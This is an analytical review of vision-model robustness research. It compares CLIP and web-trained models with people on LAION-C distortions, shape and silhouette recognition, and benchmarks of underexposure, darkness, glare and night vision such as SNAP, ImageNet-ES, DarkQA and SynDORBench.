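Language may still be what makes diverse training data practical, because captions let researchers train on hundreds of millions of images that nobody has labelled by hand. But a large collection doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six public sources of images and captions, and found that no single source was best on every shift. Mixing sources often produced a less robust model than training on the best source alone.

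Diverse training data could explain a network's robustness in two ways. The network might learn general features that carry over to unfamiliar images, or the training data might be more likely to include images like those in the test. Only the first would help with conditions that don't appear in web images.

### Removing the images that resemble the tests

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate robustness from prior exposure to the test conditions by retraining CLIP without images suspected of being too similar to the test images. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so the researchers used LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million web images with captions.

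For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. The remaining collection was still very large, but its nearest images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's were. If close matches explained CLIP's advantage, a model trained on this collection should have lost most of that advantage.

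Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches could not account for CLIP's performance, though they did make training more efficient. When the researchers instead discarded images unlike the tests, the remaining 100 million images, a quarter of the original collection, were enough to match CLIP's original accuracy on the shifted tests.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reached a less favourable conclusion. They sorted LAION images by style. The sets included LAION-Natural, with about 57 million ordinary photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images. CLIP models trained only on LAION-Natural, and therefore without drawings, did much worse at recognising objects in renditions. The researchers concluded that examples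 of the same style in the training data explained a significant portion of CLIP's performance. In their view, web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalisation to new styles.

The two experiments removed different training images, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Suppose the test image is a pencil sketch of a violin. The 2023 method removes the LAION images closest to it, perhaps other pencil sketches of violins, but leaves ink drawings of cellos and cartoons of guitars. A network can still learn from these how drawings relate to objects. The 2024 method removes all of these images. Together, the results suggest that CLIP doesn't need near copies of the test image in its training data, but relies heavily on images in the same style.

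### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Neither experiment covers corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, which ImageNet-C tests. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that any model trained on web images has already encountered them. People often upload grainy night shots, blurred snapshots, misty landscapes and heavily compressed JPEGs, and few of these are filtered out. The researchers searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images for all four groups of corruption. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean either that a model can handle unfamiliar conditions or that its training images included noise and blur.

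Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not prepare a network even for another kind of random noise.

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that they expected to be rare even among billions of web images. They chose these from a larger pool because they challenged current models and varied in difficulty for people. They did not aim for realism, and they accept that a distortion must be highly artificial to be new to such models. The table describes the six and gives accuracy for one large CLIP model before and after it trained on them.

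| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | Bent vertical line segments replace the image but keep its colours | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Horizontal strips shift sideways and the colour channels separate | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |
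| Geometric Shapes | Overlapping circles, squares and stars cover it | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Patches from other images cover it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. People cannot easily choose among 1,000 classes, so Li and colleagues grouped 285 of them into 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat, chair and tool. Random guessing is correct 6.25% of the time. Each category has 273 photographs, and each photograph appears with all six distortions at five strengths, for a total of 131,040 images. The researchers set the strongest level so that either people or a mid-sized network performed at chance.

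Li and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C:

- Models found it harder. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories their scores bunched together near the top, while on LAION-C they were lower and spread widely.
- Its images are further from LAION's in the features of a CLIP encoder. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of features in two collections, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

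The difficulty of LAION-C is weak evidence that its distortions are new to the models, since a distortion can also be hard because it destroys information. The feature distance is further evidence, but it depends on what one encoder picks up. Some of the distortions also resemble images on the web, where photomosaics and "glitch art" are established genres. The evidence supports calling LAION-C much less familiar than ImageNet-C, but not calling it entirely new.

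### What training on the distortions changes

To check that the test was solvable, Li and colleagues further trained a large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches) on over 336,000 distorted photographs from ImageNet's training set. The model had already been trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet. Its average accuracy on the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

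After the extra training, the model's accuracy on Stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, with no change in the test's difficulty or the model's size. The distorted images therefore contained enough information for a network to classify most of them, but the model had failed to use much of it before the extra training.

This also shows how much training on the test conditions can raise a robustness score. Someone who saw only the second set of results might conclude that the model copes well with unexpected damage, when it had been trained on exactly that damage. Similar training could also have raised a web-trained model's score on ImageNet-C, though the experiment does not establish by how much. Li and colleagues advise against training on LAION-C for anything but analysis, because that would spoil it as a test of unfamiliar conditions.

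### The best models against the best people

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, including large networks trained on web images, older ones such as ResNet, and large models trained only on ImageNet. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two vision-language models that have since been superseded, on a subset of the images. The distortions were difficult for both.

Nineteen people recruited from a university did the same task in a dark laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They completed 11,400 trials and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

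For each distortion and strength, the researchers compared the best person with the best model. The best model did much better on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. The two were close on Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, and people beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. A few years earlier, people had outperformed networks by a wide margin on distorted images.

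People still outperformed most of the 58 models on Mosaic and Glitched images, and older networks such as ResNet were particularly far behind. Li and colleagues reported the best results because old models included for comparison would have lowered the average. The best results are a fair way to judge what current technology can do, but a buyer can learn little from them about an arbitrary model.

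Sampling error probably favours the humans. If the experiment spread its trials evenly, each person saw about 20 images per distortion and strength. When true accuracy is near 50%, a score from 20 images has a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest of 19 such scores probably overstates that person's accuracy. Each model's score is based on 4,368 images, so it is much more precise.

The models also had an advantage, because most had trained on ImageNet and the test photographs were typical ImageNet photographs apart from the distortions. Such a model may have learned that boats tend to appear on water, and may use whatever water is still visible between the stickers. Li and colleagues think it very likely that the models used background pixels. That is a legitimate way to find the answer in this test, but it would fail on a boat in a car park.

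### Do models make the same mistakes as people?

Two observers with the same accuracy can fail on quite different images. Error consistency, written κ, measures how often they are both right or both wrong, compared with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they share 10 of their 20 mistakes, they agree on 80 images, and κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or 0.375. If they made exactly the same mistakes, κ would be 1.

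On LAION-C, κ between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as earlier work found for older models on other images. Li and colleagues take this to mean that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They write that the models succeed through "super-human strategies".

That interpretation needs some care, because the maximum possible κ is lower when one observer is much more accurate than the other. If a person is right on 60 of 100 images and a model is right on 90, they can agree on at most 70, which happens when the person also misses the 10 images the model gets wrong. The expected agreement is 58%, so κ could be no higher than 0.29. Some of the low values may therefore reflect the models' higher accuracy, but this can't explain all of them, because κ was sometimes near zero, well below that maximum.

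Earlier evidence points the other way. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people in 2021 and found that the models trained on the most data made the most human-like errors, according to *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025). Both results can be true, because more data may bring a model's errors closer to people's while still leaving a large gap.

### Texture and shape

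Research on how networks and people differ has centred on shape for most of a decade. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) set out the "texture hypothesis" that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design at the time, depend more on an object's surface texture than on its overall shape. Earlier work had shown that networks could do well on ImageNet using only small patches, without fitting them together.

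Researchers tested whether people and networks rely more on shape or texture by using images in which the two conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people chose either the shape or the texture category, they chose shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50. The researchers then repainted ImageNet's training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose shape 81% of the time, so the original network's preference for texture came largely from its training data rather than its design.

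In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) reached the related conclusion that networks register short pieces of contour but not how the pieces fit together. When they disrupted an object's overall shape but kept its local edges, human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks' labels stayed the same. When they made small changes along the edges instead, the networks failed but people still recognized the objects.

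The conflict test has a weakness, which is that it counts only answers that match one of the two cues. A network that answers "cat" (the shape) for 20 images, "elephant" (the texture) for 60 and something else for the other 20 gets a shape score of 25%, because the calculation leaves out the 20 failures. A preference for texture also doesn't prove that a network can't use shape.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) describes an alternative in which researchers suppress one cue at a time and measure how much performance drops. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its performance without texture and 83% without global shape, so it did not depend completely on either. On this evidence, CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and newer designs and training methods reduce that reliance. This contradicts the claim that CNNs are biased towards texture but is consistent with Baker and colleagues'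 findings on local edges.

More recent tests can be solved only by using the arrangement of parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses pairs of images built from the same 16 square patches, which depict one object in one order and a different object in another. The top performers among 86 models included DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, all trained on large image collections without relying on ImageNet-style labels. Broadly trained models can therefore also be good at recognizing overall shape.

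### Recognition from the outline alone

In September 2026, a team led by Biyu He at New York University published a much larger comparison of people and networks in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), He, first author Mugihiko Kato and their colleagues tested more than 200 networks, with widely varying designs and training methods. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways:

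- Solid black silhouettes kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- Patches of texture, such as fur, had no recognisable outline.
- Many small copies of an object filled the frame, which preserved its inner details but destroyed its usual outline.

When only the silhouette could identify the object, every network did worse than the human participants. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung (2026), in an article under the same headline, reported that networks sometimes mistook cats for a "crossword puzzle". That label is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which suggests that at least some of the networks used those classes.

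*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents the result as a structural problem that more data or larger models will not solve. The 200 networks share the failure, so it isn't confined to one design. But they may also share a kind of training, so the result doesn't show that scale is no help. Voss also reports that the leading explanation is training on large passive datasets, in which texture is a reliable clue to the label. If so, the data is at least part of the cause.

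Research on broken outlines also suggests that scale matters. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, describe an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks identified objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, from scattered fragments of their contours. People were highly accurate even when little of the outline remained, and the networks were far behind. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that most models performed near chance, and only those trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. The gap therefore isn't fixed, though closing it with more data may be expensive.

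Silhouettes are also a narrow test of shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that internal contours, shading and attached shadows also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints. The silhouette of a mug seen from above is a disc with a small bump, but a photograph from the same angle shows the rim and the hollow inside. Networks that fail on the silhouette may still recognise the photograph.

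### Do the two findings conflict?

LAION-C suggests that the best models have caught up with people on unfamiliar images, while the New York study suggests that no model has. The two tests differ in almost every way.

| | LAION-C | New York study |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Photographs with artificial damage | Silhouettes, isolated textures and tiled objects |
| Cues left to use | Usually some colour, texture, parts and background | In silhouettes, the outline alone |
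| Categories | 16 | 48 |
| Models | 58 | More than 200 |
| Comparison | Best model with best person | All networks with human participants |
| Result | Best models equal or better on most distortions | All networks worse on silhouettes |

Most of the difference comes from the visual cues left in each image. Stickers and geometric shapes hide parts of a photograph but leave fragments of fur, wheel or sky visible. A network trained on billions of images can use all of these, including some that people wouldn't notice in 2.5 seconds. A silhouette has no such fragments, so the network has to rely on the outline, the cue it uses least well.

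The two tests' results agree where the tests are most similar. Vertical Lines keeps an image's colours but breaks up its texture and edges, so an observer has to put the whole together from scattered pieces. At its highest strength, people did better than all 58 models.

Comparing people with the best model instead of the typical one makes LAION-C's results look more favourable, because most of its models were worse than people on some distortions. But it would not have reversed the New York study's result, because no network there matched people on silhouettes. The choice of models to test could matter more. The contour experiments suggest that a few models trained on billions of images might do much better than the rest, and a sample of 200 networks is only informative about such models if it includes them.

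A claim that a model is "human-level" therefore needs to specify the task. LAION-C supports the claim that the best models can sort damaged photographs into a few familiar categories at least as well as people who get a short look, but not the broader claim that they see as people do. *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (University of Auckland, 2026) reports that in clinical vision tests, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines or unfamiliar shapes.

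The New York study shows that networks are worse than people at recognising objects by outline alone, a narrower claim than its headlines suggest. This weakness could matter for a figure standing against a bright window. Silhouettes are poor evidence about partly hidden pedestrians or cars in fog, though Voss extends the finding to both. A partly hidden pedestrian still has visible clothing and limbs, and LAION-C's results with covered objects point in the opposite direction. Fog usually leaves some colour and detail on nearby objects. Neither the New York study nor LAION-C used real fog, darkness or glare, so neither can establish how a camera system will perform in those conditions.

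## How well do current systems cope with darkness, glare and changes of exposure?

Nearly all vision systems make more mistakes as photographs become darker or brighter than a well-exposed image. Large models trained on web images usually lose the least accuracy. The loss also depends on how testers darken the picture, because darkening a finished image file does less harm than reducing the light in the scene.

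### Underexposed and overexposed photographs

Kotseruba and Tsotsos measured the effect of exposure in the most detail. SNAP, their collection of tabletop photographs, has ten scenes for each of ten kinds of object, such as cups, ties, laptops and phones. Each scene shows two to five objects of one kind on a plain grey cloth. They photographed the scenes at two light levels, using 18 shutter times, seven ISO values and five lens openings at each level. They discarded photographs that were more than 95% pure black or pure white.

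The photographs were then sorted by how many stops (EV) each was above or below the exposure closest to the camera's automatic choice. A photograph at −3 EV received an eighth as much light as one taken at that reference exposure. Sorting this way distinguishes dark pictures from dark rooms, since a long shutter time can make up for weak light.

Only two of the 23 classifiers, both CLIP models, were about as accurate on SNAP as on ImageNet. The others lost between 10% and 50%. Those averages include the extreme exposures, but within two stops of the automatic exposure, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet accuracy. Most of their loss therefore came from exposure rather than from the objects or the table. Weaker models also had trouble with the objects themselves, and many of those trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the phones.

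Classifiers did worse on underexposed photographs than on overexposed ones, while the 16 detectors did worse on overexposed ones, for reasons that remain unclear. Exposure also affected the detectors more strongly. Their boxes stayed fairly well placed and false alarms fairly rare, but the number of missed objects rose quickly as photographs became more underexposed or overexposed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos suspect that the cause lies in the image networks inside the detectors, most of which were first trained on ImageNet.

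The best models could classify even extremely dark or bright photographs. ConvNeXt-XXL, a large CLIP-style network, was correct on more than 70% of photographs both when they were underexposed by five stops and when they were overexposed by eight, levels at which a person sees an almost entirely black or white frame.

Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of SNAP's groups of near-identical photographs, and some models exceeded 20%. A group counts as inconsistent if the standard deviation of the results is larger than their mean. When each answer is either right or wrong, this happens if the model gets some of the photographs right but fewer than about half. A group in which the model gets nine out of ten right is not counted, so the figure leaves out many smaller inconsistencies. Inconsistencies also occurred on well-exposed photographs, so keeping the exposure right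 does not remove them.

### Why training pictures are mostly well exposed

Large image collections contain few badly exposed pictures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that 72% of the photographs that still had camera data were taken in automatic exposure modes and 26% in manual ones. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that look right to people, and photographers who choose the settings themselves usually want the same. The settings also cluster around a few values, such as ISO 100, 200 and 400 and shutter times of 1/30, 1/60 and 1/125 of a second.

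A network trained mostly on well-exposed pictures has few very dark or very bright examples to learn from. Detectors have the same gap because they usually start from a classifier trained on ImageNet and are then trained further on COCO, which is also small by current standards.

LAION, the web collection that supplied ConvNeXt-XXL's two billion training images, has a wider range of exposures and manual settings than the older collections. Even if only 1% of those images were badly exposed, that would be 20 million examples. All the classifiers that scored above 80% on SNAP were trained on at least 400 million images. They also had at least 200 million weights, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of more varied data from that of a larger network.

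### Automatic exposure and machine vision

A network may perform poorly on a picture that suits a person. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen while varying the camera settings and switching two ceiling lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images from 200 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models they tested.

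| Model | Original file | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The two largest models, OpenCLIP-h (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2-g, lost 16 and 10 points under automatic exposure, while ResNet-50 lost 54. Good camera settings closed most of the gap. EfficientNet-B0, a network small enough for a phone, did better with the best setting than OpenCLIP-h did with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h is about 120 times larger. But the researchers found the best setting by checking which one gave the most correct answers, and a camera in use would have to find it without knowing those answers.

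These results seem to contradict SNAP, where models did best close to the automatic exposure. The difference may be due to what was photographed. A light meter can easily set the exposure for a grey cloth under even light, but a glowing screen surrounded by darkness could cause it to overexpose the picture. Baek and colleagues offer another explanation, that automatic exposure is designed to suit human taste. Some of the photographs that models classified best were so pale that people had trouble telling what they showed.

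Automatic exposure kept accuracy steadier when the lighting changed. Switching the lamps changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure but by up to 18.2 points with fixed manual settings, so no single fixed setting works for every room.

Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, found a similar loss with a mid-sized CLIP model. Its accuracy fell from 87.6% on the original files to 49.0% on the automatic exposures in ImageNet-ES, and to 37.7% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, a version with six lighting conditions from *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025). When they took 27 photographs of each scene at different settings and combined the model's answers on the most suitable ones, accuracy rose to 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. Taking the 27 photographs requires about 2.4 seconds, during which the scene must stay still.

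ImageNet-ES is a good test of camera settings but a limited test of lighting, because it photographs pictures on a screen. The screen emits light instead of reflecting it, and it is flat, so the lamps cannot cast new shadows or highlights on the objects in the picture.

### People and models looking at dark pictures

Kotseruba and Tsotsos also asked 43 people and 13 VLMs to name or count the objects in SNAP. The people saw 8,600 of the photographs on a calibrated monitor in a dark room. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise. The short display was meant to limit people to a first impression, which makes the comparison with a network fairer but lowers human scores.

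Across all exposures, people averaged 66% accuracy. Four VLMs equalled or beat them, led by Qwen2-VL-7B at 77% and DeepSeek-VL-7B at 74%. On well-exposed photographs people did better than the VLMs, peaking at 89%, while the three best VLMs reached 77% to 80%. Their overall average was low because they could only guess once a photograph was more than about three stops underexposed. On overexposed photographs people remained highly accurate and beat nearly every VLM.

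Part of the models' deficit on good photographs came from formatting errors, which had little to do with vision. Answers that ignored the requested format were marked wrong, and several models wrote long explanations when asked for one number. When models could pick the kind of object from a list, the four best VLMs did better than people, whose best score was 98.3%.

Park and colleagues tested darkness in more steps with their benchmark, DarkQA. It has 3,911 views of 52 scanned homes and about 9,400 multiple-choice questions on them, such as whether the picture contains a cushion or which object is closest. Each view comes in its original form and at five levels of darkness. The last column of the table below shows how much of the brightness scale is left, using the gamma calculation from the start of the report.

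| Level | Stops removed | Light remaining | Pixel value of pure white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0 | 100% | 255 |
| L1 | 2 | 25% | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 6% | 72 |
| L3 | 6 | 1.6% | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 0.6% | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 0.2% | 15 |

Every level has two versions, one that is only darker and one that also has simulated sensor noise. The models were GPT-4o and six open VLMs with 7 to 32 billion weights from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families. All of them became less accurate as the pictures got darker, and noise made the decline steeper. GPT-4o did best throughout. With noise, accuracies at L4 and L5 fell as low as 30 to 35%, about the same as random guessing, which scores 33% on this mix of questions. At L5 some VLMs did worse than GPT-4 did from the text alone.

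Their wrong answers followed a pattern. In the darkest pictures, one of the LLaVA models answered "black" to 88% of the questions about colour, although black was correct for only 15%. It called 67% of the rooms living rooms, about twice the true share. When asked whether an object was present, it missed 89% of the objects that were there but reported only 5% of those that were not. A household robot with this weakness would err in the dark mainly by overlooking objects.

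Park and colleagues applied the same noisy darkening to OpenEQA, a test of open-ended questions about what a camera recorded while moving through a home. GPT-4o's score fell from 75.0% on the original pictures to 72.4% at L2 and 66.8% at L4. People's scores fell from 85.1% to 74.2% and 50.7%. As in SNAP, people scored higher than models in good light but lost more in the dark.

This advantage applies to dark photographs and may not extend to dark places, where a person's eyes adapt. A network reads pixel values directly, so it can use the difference between values of 2 and 5, which is very hard to see on a monitor. GPT-4o may also have guessed some answers from the questions, since the type of room limits what is likely to be in it.

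### What brightening can recover

Park and colleagues tried brightening pictures with DarkIR, a network that restores dark photographs, before giving them to the VLM. This raised accuracy considerably at L4 and L5 but lowered it at L1 to L3, and it never brought accuracy back to the level of well-lit pictures. The results are probably mixed because restoration makes a dark picture more like the VLM's training data but can also smooth away real detail or add false detail. At the mild levels the VLM can still process the original, so the harm may outweigh the benefit.

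Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same mixed effect with simulated night vision in *SynDORBench*. They rendered outdoor scenes as a typical fixed security camera would record them, with one person standing 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres away, and asked whether a person was visible. Their night-vision version brightens the dark picture, removes noise and increases local contrast, but adds no light to the scene. They tested 16 open VLMs with up to 8 billion weights, GPT-4o-mini, and YOLO11x, a widely used detector. The table shows results for six of the 18 models, averaged over the three distances.

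| Model | Day: accuracy | Night: accuracy | Night vision: accuracy | Night: F1 | Night vision: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 78.0 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.5 | 64.3 | 76.4 | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 92.8 | 68.4 | 79.0 | 61.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.8 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 70.7 | 67.2 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 99.5 | 77.0 | 85.8 | 69.1 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 52.4 | 53.1 |

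Most of these models lost about 20 to 25 points of accuracy at night. Night-vision processing recovered about half of GPT-4o-mini's loss, but it helped YOLO11x very little and made Qwen2.5-VL-7B worse.

The F1 score here gives equal weight to "person" and "no person", so a model that nearly always says yes scores poorly. Gemma 3 4B has the highest accuracy at night but one of the lower F1 scores, which suggests that it nearly always says yes. Yee and colleagues report only accuracy for daytime pictures, probably because every one contains a visible person. If so, a model that always answered yes would score 100% on them. Some of the apparent collapse at night may therefore come from a harder task, since the night pictures include people too faint for a human to make out.

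Yee and colleagues conclude that all the VLMs are effectively unusable at night. In the unprocessed night pictures, the only F1 score above 80 at any single distance was Gemma 3n E4B's 81 at 23 metres. However, the pictures are computer graphics, and the midnight setting is deliberately extreme. A car park with working lamps would be easier.

### Glare, coloured light and shadows

Overexposure is the condition in these tests closest to glare, because both clip pixels to white. SNAP suggests that overexposure impairs detectors more than it impairs classifiers or people. But glare from a low sun or a headlamp usually overwhelms one part of the picture, while light scattered inside the lens reduces contrast elsewhere. An evenly overexposed photo of a table is therefore only a rough guide to what happens when another car approaches at night.

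People largely compensate for coloured light, an ability called colour constancy, which *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) sets out to test in VLMs. According to *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026), people judge the colour of the light poorly and inconsistently but still identify the colours of objects reliably. SNAP doesn't test colour constancy, since the researchers set the white balance by hand for each light level.

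*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tests a related ability, recognising a material when the lighting changes. The researchers rendered objects in 135 materials, ten shapes and six lighting environments. In the simplest task, a person or model sees a reference object and picks which of two others has the same material. Either the lighting or the shape differs from the reference, so a shiny surface may show quite different highlights. The researchers collected 21,000 answers from 420 people and another 21,000 from each of 12 open VLMs.

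The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, coped better with changes of lighting than with changes of shape. It chose correctly 79.9% of the time when the lighting changed, slightly above people's 77.3%, and 74.1% of the time when the shape changed, below people's 83.1%. Adding a third candidate lowered everyone's scores, but the pattern was the same. The objects were well lit, so we can infer little from these results about performance in darkness.

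None of these tests isolates strong shadows. SynDORBench includes morning, noon and evening sun, with shadows of different lengths, but it combines them into one daytime score.

### Why the studies disagree

Across studies, the effect of darkness ranges from moderate losses of accuracy to complete failure. ConvNeXt-XXL still classified most of SNAP's photographs correctly at five stops of underexposure, while some models in DarkQA did no better than guessing at 7.5 to 9 stops. The two tests used different models, tasks and levels of darkness.

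Noise also matters, and its amount depends on how a picture became dark. Suppose a pixel on a pale surface collects 10,000 photons and one on a slightly darker surface collects 9,000. Photon noise is about 100, so the difference between the surfaces is ten times the noise. Darkening the finished file by four stops shrinks both the difference and the noise, so their ratio stays close to ten, apart from rounding. A network can still distinguish the surfaces, much as it could if the brightness were turned back up.

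If the scene has four stops less light and the camera settings stay the same, the pixels collect about 625 and 563 photons. The noise is 25, so the difference is only 2.5 times as large as the noise. At 7.5 stops the counts are about 55 and 50 with noise of about 7, and a single pair of pixels no longer reliably shows which surface is paler. Averaging 100 neighbouring pixels improves the ratio of difference to noise tenfold, which is why a sofa can remain recognisable after the texture of its fabric is lost in the noise. Small and distant objects do not cover enough pixels for this to work.

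DarkQA removes the same amount of light at each level with and without noise, and the noisy version harmed performance more. Park and colleagues checked their simulated noise against pairs of real photographs of the same rooms in normal and low light. It matched the real noise much better than plain darkening did. However, they set the strength of the photon noise separately from the final brightness, so at the mild levels their pictures may be grainier than a real photograph with two stops less light.

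Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further with strong digital alterations of its training images. Its accuracy on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C rose from 51.0% to 57.4%, but on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES it fell from 49.6% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training images with real captures raised the ImageNet-ES figure to 55.8%. Im and colleagues also found that adding digital changes of brightness and colour did not help CLIP with automatic exposures. Later processing often cannot recover detail that the sensor did not capture.

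Noise cannot explain every disagreement. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VLAN*, found that several models planned routes about as well at night as by day. VLAN contains 1,000 outdoor and indoor scenes reconstructed from video, and it asks VLMs to guide robots, drones, wheelchair users and blind people around obstacles. The score combines success at giving directions with success at planning movements, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results for four of the seven open models:

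| Model | Day | Night | Low visibility | Dusk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.433 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.390 | 0.423 | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.335 | 0.347 | 0.259 | 0.299 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.275 | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.195 |

Four of the seven systems did slightly better at night than by day, and all seven did worse at dusk. These results don't establish that dusk is harder to see in than night, because each lighting condition uses different scenes, with different routes and obstacles. The test set also has only 100 scenes, about 13 of them at dusk if its mix matches the full collection, and Hu and colleagues give no error bars.

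The models also had less need of the three images because the prompt describes where the goal and the obstacle are, and for drones and four-legged robots it includes their coordinates and the side on which to pass. A model with this information could plan a reasonable route in complete darkness. DarkQA and SynDORBench do not provide such information, so they are better evidence of what a model can see.

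### How old are the tested models?

Most of these results are for models that newer ones have replaced. The Qwen versions give a rough timeline of the studies. Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested Qwen2-VL, Yee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL, Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL, and Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues tested Qwen3.8. The classifiers in ImageNet-ES are even older, although DINOv2 and the CLIP models are still closely related to the encoders in many current systems.

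Newer models can score much higher than older ones on AppCon-Bench's simplest matching task, where guessing scores 50%. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues measured 60.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 72.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 77.0% for the somewhat smaller Qwen3.8-27B. LLaVA-1.6, one of the models that did badly in DarkQA's dark rooms, scored 49.9% even with 34 billion weights. Newer models may have improved in the dark as well, but better recognition of well-lit materials does not show that they have, particularly where noise has destroyed the detail.

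There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. GPT-4o, the strongest one in this report with scores at several levels of darkness, dates from 2024. Hu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6, which succeeded on 90% of a sample of drone routes, compared with 69% for the best open model, but they did not break down its results by lighting.

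## Which changes of object, viewpoint, background and image geometry do the most damage?

No single change does the most damage to every vision system. In a comparison of six factors in photographs, hiding about half of the object did the most damage, and the ranking of the other five depended on the task and the images. Vision-language models lose surprisingly little accuracy when a finished image is darkened or compressed, but distortions that move or resample pixels can lower it by up to 34 points.

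### One unusual factor at a time

In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of five nuisance factors in real photographs: the object's shape, its pose (orientation towards the camera), its texture, the background and the weather. They trained networks on ordinary pictures of ten kinds of rigid object, such as cars, chairs, boats and aeroplanes. They then searched the web for pictures that were unusual in one respect, with queries such as "car+hotdog", and discarded those unusual in several. Annotators recorded each object's category, bounding box and orientation, so the collection can test classification, detection and pose estimation.

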